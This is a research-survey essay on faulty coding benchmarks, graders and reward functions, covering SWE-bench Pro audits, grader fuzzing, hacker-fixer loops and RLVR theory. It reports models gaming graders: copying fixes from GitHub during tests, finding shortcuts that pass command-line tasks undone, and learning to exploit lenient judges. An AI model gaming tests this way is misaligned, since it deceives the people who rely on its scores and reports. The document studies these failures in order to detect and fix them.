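OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February mainly because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. It audited the grading only later, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision.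 In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The four kinds of fault were overly strict tests, task descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little. Agents and engineers disagreed most about the last kind, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults it missed would add to the 30%.

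OpenAI has an interest in the result, since overly strict tests lower its models' scores. But SWE-Bench Pro's own developers reached a similar figure.

### The makers' reply

Scale AI responded in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Da also worked on the original. The table shows the main fault in each task.

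| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or setup is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30% because more than half of it comes from the grading software and setup. For example, the old software sometimes couldn't install the hidden tests if an agent had edited the same file, so a correct patch failed. OpenAI's four groups don't cover this implementation flaw. The three kinds of fault that do match OpenAI's (unstated requirements, contradictions and tests that miss part of the change) affect 190 tasks, or 26%.

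Engineers corrected the instructions but almost never changed the tests. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the developer's fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. In one task, a program had to list a Mac's installed applications. The test required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions produced "Sample.app". No system had solved the task, but once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked did so. This is good evidence that many of the last failures on the old benchmark were caused by flaws in the benchmark. On V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

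Dan and colleagues also stopped models from looking up answers during the test, a problem separate from faulty tests and contamination. One leading model had copied developers' fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when the researchers blocked access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because of this kind of copying. Other users modified Pro themselves. For example, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a Chinese model, still gives a Pro score, but from a setup that hides the fixes recorded in the project history.

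The weak point of V2 is false positives. Dan and colleagues found tests that miss part of the change in only 34 tasks, fewer than 5%. Yu and colleagues had earlier tried their method on 150 Pro tasks and could strengthen the tests for about half of them, as on Verified. Some of their new tests may be too strict, but the gap between 5% and half suggests that V2 still accepts wrong patches. Some of the 99.4% may therefore be wrong. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that their precautions don't address answers memorised in training.

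### Why reviewers kept missing the faults

The 2024 screening did help. The developers flagged 61% of the original tasks for unfair tests, while OpenAI later confirmed faults in 16% of Verified, although nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks as closely. But screening can still leave many faulty tasks when most were faulty to begin with. Suppose 700 of 1,000 tasks have a fault and each of three reviewers notices it half the time. All three miss the fault in one of every eight faulty tasks, so about 88 get through along with the 300 good ones and make up 23% of the screened set.

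Three reviewers may miss the same faults. To see that a test is unfair, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that it would reject. This is hard for someone who has just read the developer's fix, which makes one way of solving the problem look obvious. Dan and colleagues in effect tested this. First, a model compared instructions, tests and fixes, and a person reviewed its flags. This identified 161 tasks. They then ran four agent setups on every task and had a model examine why attempts failed, which exposed another 39 suspicious tasks. In 2024 such a check would have revealed less, because agents then usually failed for reasons unrelated to faults in the tasks.

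Faults were easier for OpenAI to find in 2026 because it could concentrate on tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are more common. The reviewers in 2024 may also have noticed some of these faults and underrated them. OpenAI kept tasks whose faults the reviewers rated as minor, but a detail that looks minor to a reviewer who knows the answer can cause an agent without the answer to fail.

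SWE-Bench Pro inherited the problem because its makers took tests from the same source and tried to write better instructions for them. Scale AI presents this as an advantage on its research site, Scale Labs, because experts clarify vague issues "instead of discarding" them. That could work, as V2 later showed, but the writers had to notice every detail the tests depend on, and larger changes involve more of these details. Reviewers looked for tests that were too broad, but Deng and colleagues don't mention checking for tests that were too strict or too weak.

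A benchmark mined from GitHub can have better tests than SWE-bench Pro does. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to grade the tests of several benchmarks and set a minimum quality score. Only 461 of the 731 Pro tasks (63%) met it, compared with 278 of 300 (93%) in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages and had more manual selection. The scores depend on a single model's judgement, but the same model graded both benchmarks.

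### From a wrong score to a wrong lesson

Developers also train agents on tasks like these, with the hidden tests deciding the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, name four widely used collections, SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. All four admit a task by SWE-bench's rule that the tests must fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. The team behind *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) released another 4,723 issue-based tasks for reinforcement learning. (Jimenez and colleagues' own training set of 19,000 examples is different, because models learn from it by imitating the developers' fixes and no tests are involved.)

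Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When either model suspected that a test was unfair, both wrote alternative fixes and ran them, and a fault counted only if the tests rejected a fix that the model considered reasonable. By this standard, the tests for 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%) reject correct fixes. The figure may be somewhat high, since two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect tests without seeing the verdicts and both agreed on only 33. About a quarter of the patches that passed on the cleaned tasks were wrong.

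Many teams drop tasks that the model never solves, assuming they are too hard. This removes many faulty tasks but hardly affects what the model learns, because under GRPO a task on which every attempt gets zero has no effect on training. Faulty tasks do affect training when the model sometimes passes them. In one such task, the issue asked for a warning that a feature was going away but didn't specify the wording. All eight of the model's attempts added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for reproducing a sentence that wasn't in the task, much as the strict tests in Verified reward models that remember the answer.

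To test whether faulty grading harms training, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 points on Pro V2, averaged over three runs. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The effect is small, and on each benchmark the score ranges of the two sets of runs overlap. Still, this is a direct test, which most of the driving and robot rewards lack.

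Adding tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference, but the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. The comparison also relied on the ordinary tests of Verified and Pro, which accept many wrong patches, so the model's score might not have changed even if it had learned to write fewer such patches.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In November 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the score on that part would also appear. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

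OpenAI's audits show why this would be useful. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the share of broken tasks in Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate an old score to exclude the broken tasks or check whether OpenAI and Scale AI found the same ones. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, released every verdict with the code that supports it. The work is also manageable, since Scale AI's engineers settled 200 flagged tasks in 404 hours, about two hours each.

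But an audit trail is only as useful as the audit behind it. SWE-bench Verified already had much of such a trail, because in 2024 OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings and instructions along with the benchmark. Readers could learn that three developers had checked each task and that OpenAI had thrown out two thirds of them, which sounds reassuring. The trail would also have needed to state, just as clearly, that nobody had checked whether wrong patches could pass.

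People who quote a score can also omit the record of the benchmark's problems and repairs. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now admit in footnotes that models may have memorised some of the tasks, yet still publish the headline scores. People who copied Meta-World numbers left out the footnote about its reward versions, and they would probably have left out a longer document too. For internal benchmarks, the company would write its own record and outsiders couldn't verify it. But even a count of repaired and removed tasks, like the one Epoch AI gave for FrontierMath, would be more than most companies publish now.

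The second score is the best part of the proposal because it can appear beside the first in the same table. A buyer who saw that the top agent on Verified scored 78.8% with the original tests and 62.2% with stronger ones would know something was wrong without reading an audit. If the table also showed the agent dropping from first place to fifth, the buyer might choose a different agent.

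## Audits of shared training environments and their graders

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 looked at shared environments and graders outside software repair. They found some graders that reject right answers and some that accept wrong ones. Training experiments suggest that rejecting right answers mostly slows a model's learning, while accepting wrong answers can ruin the model if it learns to produce them.

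*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests four mathematics graders. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews runs marked as failures by five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to pass command-line tasks without doing them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) checks whether two benchmarks detect changes nobody asked for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automatically generates wrong outputs to see which graders accept.

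| Audit | Sample | How a fault was established | Direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin | Rewrites of 4,990 correct answers, four graders | The rewriting can't change the value | Rejects right answers | 4.8% to 46.2% of rewrites |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 runs marked as failures | Two models labelled every run, and people reviewed 104 | Rejects successes, or the task is impossible | 23 runs (15.3%) |
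| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | Models looked for shortcuts, and another model judged the passing runs | Accepts undone work | 323 tasks (16%) |
| Abrich, AppWorld | 48 correct runs, each with its last change repeated | Counters in the database | Accepts extra changes | 6 runs |
| Abrich, WorkArena | 36 correct forms, each with an extra field filled in | The saved record | Accepts extra changes | 36 runs |
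| Ray | 60 wrong answers given to math-verify | Labels fixed in advance | Accepts wrong answers | 10 answers |

### Right answers that graders reject

Xin took correct answers and rewrote them without changing their value, for example by turning a fraction into a decimal. A grader that rejects the rewritten answer is therefore wrong, and nobody has to judge the case. Xin counted a rejection only when the grader is described as handling that kind of rewrite.

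The four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-verify, the package that graded INTELLECT-3's mathematics training, accepted the fewest when set to read plain expressions. With its default setting, which reads LaTeX formulas, it accepted 79.9%, and the two settings gave different results for 49.9% of the answers. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the default setting, and even a full stop after the answer could cause one.

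Xin ran no models and counted every rewrite equally, however rarely a model would produce it, so these percentages don't measure the share of right answers that a model loses in training. They do show that a paper leaves out important information if it names only the grading package.

Another of the four graders gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because its parser failed, and accepted all the rest. It also accepts some wrong answers, because its numerical check allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000. An answer that is off by one therefore passes whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more.

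Dong and colleagues had to judge cases because a computer-use task can have several acceptable outcomes. Two models from different companies labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then separately reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The benchmarks had marked 16 successful runs as failures. Another 7 runs were on tasks that no agent could have completed, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. Five more remained unclear. WebArena had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, and WorkArena none of 24.

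Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish bad tasks from bad verdicts in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). As Abrich describes it, they separate task validity from outcome validity, which requires the verdict to match what the agent achieved. They found that τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help customers, passes an empty response on some tasks. τ-bench compares the final database with a target, so an agent that does nothing should match the target when no change is needed.

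### Work that graders don't check

Zhong and colleagues gave 1,968 tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and told them to look for a way to pass without solving the task. The models couldn't read the grader's code. They passed 4,848 times, and a model judge classed 75% of these runs as shortcuts. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a suspected shortcut and confirmed every one. One task asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Its grader checks what a status command prints, but not whether the command is genuine or a display is running.

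A task counts among the 323 if at least one attempt succeeded, so more attempts or stronger models would probably raise the count. The figure doesn't measure how often agents take such shortcuts without being told to. The 323 include 13 of the 89 tasks in the popular Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the problem isn't limited to obscure collections.

Abrich studied runs that do the task and also change something else. For this audit, Abrich started with each benchmark's own solution, altered one step, ran the result, and checked the saved data to confirm that the alteration had taken effect.

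AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one of its tasks, an agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner, which takes three requests. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests check who received a request and for how much, but not how many requests were sent. A task about queueing songs had the same gap. Of 48 runs with a repeated step, 39 passed, but in 33 of those 39 the repetition had added nothing to the database. The other six came from three versions of the dinner task and three of the song task. Adding one line per task to check the number of new records made the tests reject all six and still accept the correct runs.

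WorkArena gives agents office tasks on ServiceNow, a business platform. Abrich filled in a form correctly but also filled in one field that the task didn't mention. When called once, after submission, the grader passed all 36 completed runs. A script on the page is supposed to detect changes to other fields, but its record is stored on the page and is lost when submitting the form loads a new one. When Abrich called the grader after every field, it caught all 12 runs in which the extra field came first but missed 8 of the 12 in which that field came last.

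Dong and colleagues had found no wrong verdict in their 24 WorkArena runs. The two results are consistent because all 24 runs had failed, while the runs with extra fields all passed. An audit of failures alone would have made WorkArena look like the most reliable of the five benchmarks.

Both graders were good at checking whether the task had been done. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other 9 were correct anyway because the omitted value was the form's default. Abrich had read the graders' code before choosing the alterations, so the contrast partly reflects that choice. (Abrich's company also develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions.) But an August 2026 study by Sun, which Abrich cites, found something similar. Graders from three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes, and all ten they missed were outside the task.

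The dinner task is already used in training. Three recent methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the public training set, which contains all three versions of the dinner task. Their rewards depend only on the tests, so a run that sends a duplicate request would earn the same full reward as a correct one. Training therefore wouldn't push a model towards sending duplicates, but it also wouldn't correct a model that already sends them, as some do. Of the 249 published AppWorld runs that create a payment request, 29 repeat the call, though all 29 failed.

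### Fuzzing a grader

In software testing, fuzzing means automatically generating many odd inputs and recording which ones make a program misbehave. To fuzz a grader, a tester starts with tasks whose right answers are known. A program alters those answers in many ways and labels each result right or wrong. The tester then runs the grader on all of them and uses the wrong answers that the grader accepted to identify the missing check. After adding the check, the tester searches again, often starting from variations on the answers that got through before.

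Ray tested graders for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, pairing each with a stricter version. The arithmetic grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83%) when it took any matching number as the answer. Ray had built the faults in on purpose, so this rate isn't evidence about real graders, but the test is useful for comparing repairs. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

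Ray also ran a small test on real packages. All ten wrong answers that math-verify accepted mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on the task's instructions, and Ray treats it as a difference in strictness. jsonschema, a package for checking structured data, accepted none of 80 bad outputs, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't show whether it can tell good data from bad.

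The hacker-fixer loop in Zhong and colleagues' paper works like fuzzing, but uses language models instead of fixed alterations. One model looks for a shortcut, a second repairs the grader, and a third solves the task honestly to check that the repaired grader still accepts real work. The third model is needed because repairs can block legitimate solutions. When the team tested repairs against only a single reference solution, the fixer blocked a valid way of compiling code.

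On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop reduced the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. One likely reason is that the KernelBench tasks tested all use the same grader, so both faults and repairs carry over from one task to the others. The final grader for the first task consisted entirely of code the fixer wrote while working on other tasks.

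A tester needs a way to check answers without relying on the grader, and the training log can't provide one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training on a grader's verdicts. When a grader accepts an answer, the reward, the model's update and the log are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A monitor that reads only the log therefore can't distinguish a training run full of wrongly accepted answers from one without any, so someone has to check some of the accepted answers independently. In the paper's experiments, checking some of them and feeding the results back into training was enough to reduce wrong acceptances and raise accuracy.

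### Charging stations and simulated robots

Similar errors occur outside language models, often in the environment's code. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) audits a benchmark in which five kinds of agent assign electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. The audit found five faults, none of which stopped the simulation or produced an impossible number.

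One fault shrank the penalty for detours to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size for the neural-network agents. The program divided the distance by 10,000 to scale it to between 0 and 1 for the networks, then passed the scaled value to the reward function, which divided it by 10,000 again. A simpler agent that stored its experience in a table used the distance in metres and received the full penalty. The two kinds of agent were therefore trained on different rewards, although the comparison between them was meant to be fair.

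Another fault came from a shared source of random numbers. The researchers gave each agent the same seed so that all would face the same station breakdowns. But the agents drew their own random choices from the same sequence as the breakdowns, and some drew up to 64 numbers per learning step while the random baseline drew one, so the breakdowns soon differed between agents. A third fault was that a penalty applied at every time step instead of once per event, which inflated a count of rejected cars by a factor of up to 125.

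The corrections didn't overturn any results. The team had compared two versions of the reward on 24 measures, and none of the differences was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. Another 56 runs with the random-number fault corrected didn't change this. Moumni and colleagues say that an audit of one project can't show how common such faults are.

Gou and Lu, whose ledger compares the environment's records with the trainer's, list faults in better-known software. Under one setting, Gymnasium 1.3 omitted the first reward of most episodes from its statistics. PettingZoo 1.22, a library for environments with several agents, rounded some continuous actions to whole numbers. A program for training on SMACv2 treated the empty steps after an agent's death as real experience. Such faults are hard to see in learning curves because repeated runs vary so much anyway.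 On the Pendulum task, corrupting a single value changed the final return by a median of 15 points, while the ordinary spread between random seeds was 11.

In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) sorted through 2,787 posts, bug reports and code changes to see which faults developers run into. A poorly designed reward function appeared 15 times and missing reward scaling 7 times. Their collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, so it would miss, for example, a detour penalty that shrank to zero undetected.

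### When random errors still teach the right behaviour

If errors are random, a model can learn from a surprisingly bad grader. Call the share of right answers that the grader accepts its true-positive rate (TPR), and the share of wrong answers that it accepts its false-positive rate (FPR). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO learning goes in the right direction as long as

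J = TPR − FPR > 0

A right answer earns TPR points on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Training favours whichever earns more. In their simplified model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer.

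For example, if a model is right half the time and its grader accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J (the difference between those acceptance rates) is 0.4. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an average advantage of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4 and wrong ones −0.4. With a perfect grader, these would be 1 and −1. The training signal is weaker but still favors right answers. A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones would make the model worse, even though it rarely rejects a right answer.

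In the theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training lasts long enough. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted. But real training runs are finite, and in this experiment errors lowered accuracy even when J was positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The survey adds that a penalty for drifting away from the original model can make the loss of accuracy permanent.

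### Why systematic false positives differ

Random errors occur regardless of what the model writes, but systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, so the model can learn to cause or avoid them.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its sums right, and the grader accepts every right answer plus any answer that contains a certain word. The word appears in 1% of answers. The grader then accepts all right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. The difference between those rates, J, is 0.99, so the grader looks almost perfect. But an answer with the word always earns a point, while one without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common until nearly every answer contains it. The grader then accepts nearly everything, J is close to zero, and the model has stopped learning arithmetic.

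Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran almost this experiment. They trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, used an exact grader to measure progress, and planted different errors in the grader that gave the rewards. Random errors and rejections that depended on the answer's format usually just slowed learning. The model learned to avoid the format the grader rejected, which suggests that a model could also learn to leave out the full stop that math-verify rejects.

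When the grader accepted any answer with the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, because the model had started writing what looked like Python code and making up the output, and this ruined its arithmetic. The model didn't learn to use a word that worked only half the time.

The initial error rate didn't predict these results. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Learning leveled off when it accepted them on both sides of the right answer. A lopsided range let fewer wrong answers through, but the model could collapse.

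Moya and colleagues derive a general condition. Let q be the share of wrong answers among those that the grader accepts, and let R, W and N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows when

(W − R)·(R − N) + q |W − R|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. It can also be negative, in which case ordinary learning works against the error. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. A model that has begun to exploit a grader therefore tends to continue exploiting it. The result assumes that the grader never rejects a right answer.

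### What the errors cost

The experiments in the table measured losses on different tests. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions at random. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TinyV*, had a small model reconsider the answers that a rule-based grader rejected. C. Zhang (2026) trained on programming problems whose tests were too weak, and Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. The anonymous study *Dose–Response of Verifier Flaws in Synthetic Agentic RL Environments* (2026) made half of the training graders too lenient. Abrich cites its result, and the other figures are in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

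| Error | Study | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests for code | C. Zhang | about 0 |
| Right answers rejected by rules | Xu and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 40% of verdicts reversed at random | Lv and colleagues | 3.8 |
| Half of the graders too lenient | *Dose–Response* | 7 |
| Key filled with the model's own errors | Zhu and Kang | 9.0 |
| Any answer with "Certainly" accepted | Egashira and colleagues | 21.3 |
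| Any answer with "python" accepted | Egashira and colleagues | 85.0 |

Not every false positive is dangerous. In the first row, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the model didn't pass more wrong programs as training went on. The largest losses come from errors that researchers chose to plant because the errors were easy to exploit. Auditing the tests in SWE-Gym gained 2 to 3 points, which may be closer to the effect of ordinary faults.

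Models also exploit graders that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that approved answers that merely began like an explanation. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of such an opening. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a flawed grader supplied the rewards to a 4-billion-parameter model while an exact grader scored every output. Training against one of the lenient graders reduced the true reward in every replication run, and significantly in most. The same paper shows that version drift can also cause errors, since an outdated grader that lacked a single rule misjudged 10% of 124,416 possible cases.

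Small losses in mathematics may make some graders look less harmful than they are, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen, and a Qwen model can improve even when its rewards are random. In one surveyed study, completely random rewards (J = 0), which shouldn't teach a model anything, raised a Qwen model's score on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer exam. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had seen the older test before.

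### Why there is no error rate for the field

The 15.3% from Dong and colleagues is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, while the 16% from Zhong and colleagues is the share of tasks on which at least one deliberate attempt to cheat succeeded. Because these are different measures, the similar figures are not evidence that the two studies agree, and their average would be meaningless.

Even two false-negative figures may not be comparable. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and all wrong ones. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the grader rejects 60 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so 13% of its rejections are mistakes. If a better model gets 900 right, the same grader rejects 90 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistakes therefore depends on the model as well as the grader, and it is easy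 to confuse with the share of right answers rejected. Xin mentions a reported false-negative rate of about 38%, while Gupta and Joshi give what looks like the same number, 38.5%, as the share of rejected answers that were right.

Audit results also depend on how auditors search. When Ray's program kept the wrong outputs that had passed and varied them, its rate of successful exploits reached 100% after one round because it was testing only those variations. Abrich's 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form. In 107 of 109 groups of similar runs, the grader gave every run the same verdict, so more runs in a group add little further evidence. Two other audits of AppWorld cited by Abrich reached different conclusions. One found evidence for all 220 successes it examined, while the other graded more often during each run and overturned 17 of 142.

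An average would also hide differences in how harmful the errors are. A model can learn to drop a full stop, and it earns nothing extra for a duplicate payment request. But a shortcut through a command-line task earns the full reward for much less work, and models have found such shortcuts when asked to.

Estimating an error rate for the field would require a random sample from a known collection of environments, such as a public hub, perhaps weighted by how often people train on them. Auditors would have to check both passes and failures, on outputs from the same models, against something more reliable than the grader. None of these audits drew such a sample. Most examined benchmarks that were already popular, and some targeted code that looked weak.

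## What replication studies and peer reviewers check

Most papers get peer review before publication and occasionally a replication afterwards, but never an audit like Xin's or Abrich's. Neither peer review nor replication does much to test the objective. Replication studies in reinforcement learning have varied almost everything except which behaviour the reward favours. In 2026 the main-track review forms of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, had no question about whether a paper's reward or metric was the right one.

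### What replication studies vary

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how much published scores depend on details that papers often omit. They trained four standard algorithms on simulated robots from OpenAI's Gym, changing one thing at a time and running each setup five times.

The random seed, which determines the starting network and other chance events, strongly affected the results. Henderson and colleagues ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with identical settings except the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

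Network size and code also affected scores. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. With identical settings, TRPO scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in the rllab library and 205 in OpenAI's Baselines library. A new method could therefore appear to beat TRPO only because its developers ran TRPO in a library where it scores poorly.

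Henderson and colleagues also multiplied every reward by a constant before training, as some earlier papers had done. DDPG, another of the four algorithms, failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01. This experiment comes closest to varying the objective, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. The experiment tested how sensitive the algorithm is to the size of the rewards.

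In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using the same settings throughout. They trained five agents per game with each implementation, for a total of 1,400 runs. A score of 0 stood for random play and 1 for a professional human tester.

Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above 1, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from one another in nine of the 56 games. At the 5% threshold Hundal and colleagues used, chance alone would produce about three such games, but some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. In Chopper Command, for example, Baselines averaged 841 points, while the other two averaged more than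 5,500.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a 2017 study that recommends settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah and has more than 300 citations. With a different DDPG implementation, the recommended network did no better than one of the alternatives, and the recommended reward scale did no better than either alternative. Only the recommended batch size still performed best. They say that two of the three outcomes "flipped", but that is a strong word for a change from a win to a tie over five runs.

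| | Henderson and colleagues | Hundal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four simulated robots | 56 Atari games, and HalfCheetah |
| Varied on purpose | Seeds, network, reward scale, code | Seeds and code, plus three settings on HalfCheetah |
| Meant to stay fixed | Which behaviour the reward favours | The same |
| Runs per setup | 5 | 5 |

### Why a faulty reward replicates

Write a published score as

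s₁ = g + b + e₁

Here g is the score the method deserves under the intended objective, b is the distortion from a faulty reward, and e₁ is the effect of one paper's seeds, settings and code. Someone who repeats the experiment with the same reward gets s₂ = g + b + e₂, so

s₁ − s₂ = e₁ − e₂

The flawed objective adds the same distortion, b, to the original score and the replication's score, so b cancels when the two are compared. A careful replication makes the remaining difference small, and matching scores look trustworthy however large b is.

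Until 2024, for example, Hopper's reward included an extra point for the step on which the robot fell. Every Hopper run that Henderson and colleagues compared would have included that point, so comparing the runs could not have exposed it.

Henderson and colleagues discovered by watching the robots that some scores were misleading. In Swimmer, where a jointed robot moves through something like water, an agent can score about 130 points by curling up and flailing. PPO averaged 107 on this task and DDPG 31, so a learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like success. On Hopper, DDPG learned only to stay upright until time ran out, which earns about 1,000 points. They treat both as failures to find the best behaviour, which is reasonable, since TRPO averaged 214 on Swimmer and nearly 3,000 on Hopper. Their advice to show recordings of the agent along with its returns would also help readers spot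 a bad reward.

A replication can expose a faulty objective if it happens to load a different copy of it, as Hundal and colleagues' did. They investigated three differences between the better PPO implementations. Two were in how the programs computed updates to the network, and removing them changed nothing. The third was the time limit on episodes. Baselines loaded the games from Gym, which let them run past 108,000 frames, while the other two implementations used Gymnasium, which stopped them at 108,000.

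When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the shorter limit, three of the nine differences disappeared. In the game Atlantis, its average fell from 2.09 million points to 0.85 million, close to the 0.88 and 0.95 million of the others. The time limit is part of the objective, because the return adds up rewards until the episode ends. So the only cause they could confirm was version drift in the games and had nothing to do with PPO. If all three implementations had loaded the games from the same library, the scores would have matched better and the time limit would probably have gone unnoticed. (Six of the nine differences remain unexplained.)

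McLean and colleagues made the same kind of comparison deliberately, training the same methods with both Meta-World rewards. Comparing copies of a reward can reveal version drift and many implementation flaws, but it can't reveal a design flaw. Two correct copies of the CARLA reward would both score driving halfway and then crashing higher than staying parked.

### What conferences ask reviewers

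NeurIPS (2026) has reviewers rate main-track papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under quality, they consider whether the work is technically sound, the evidence supports the claims and the methods are appropriate. ICML (2026) uses almost the same criteria but also asks whether the experiments are well designed. It advises reviewers to check that the experiments test the hypotheses and that the claims follow from the results.

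A determined reviewer could question the objective under several of these headings. If a paper claims that its cars drive more safely but reports only their returns, the reviewer could object that a high return doesn't imply safety. But the reviewer has to think of this objection unprompted, because neither form includes a question about whether the reward, loss or metric is the right one. The NeurIPS form mentions metrics only in a question about whether a paper introduces new ones.

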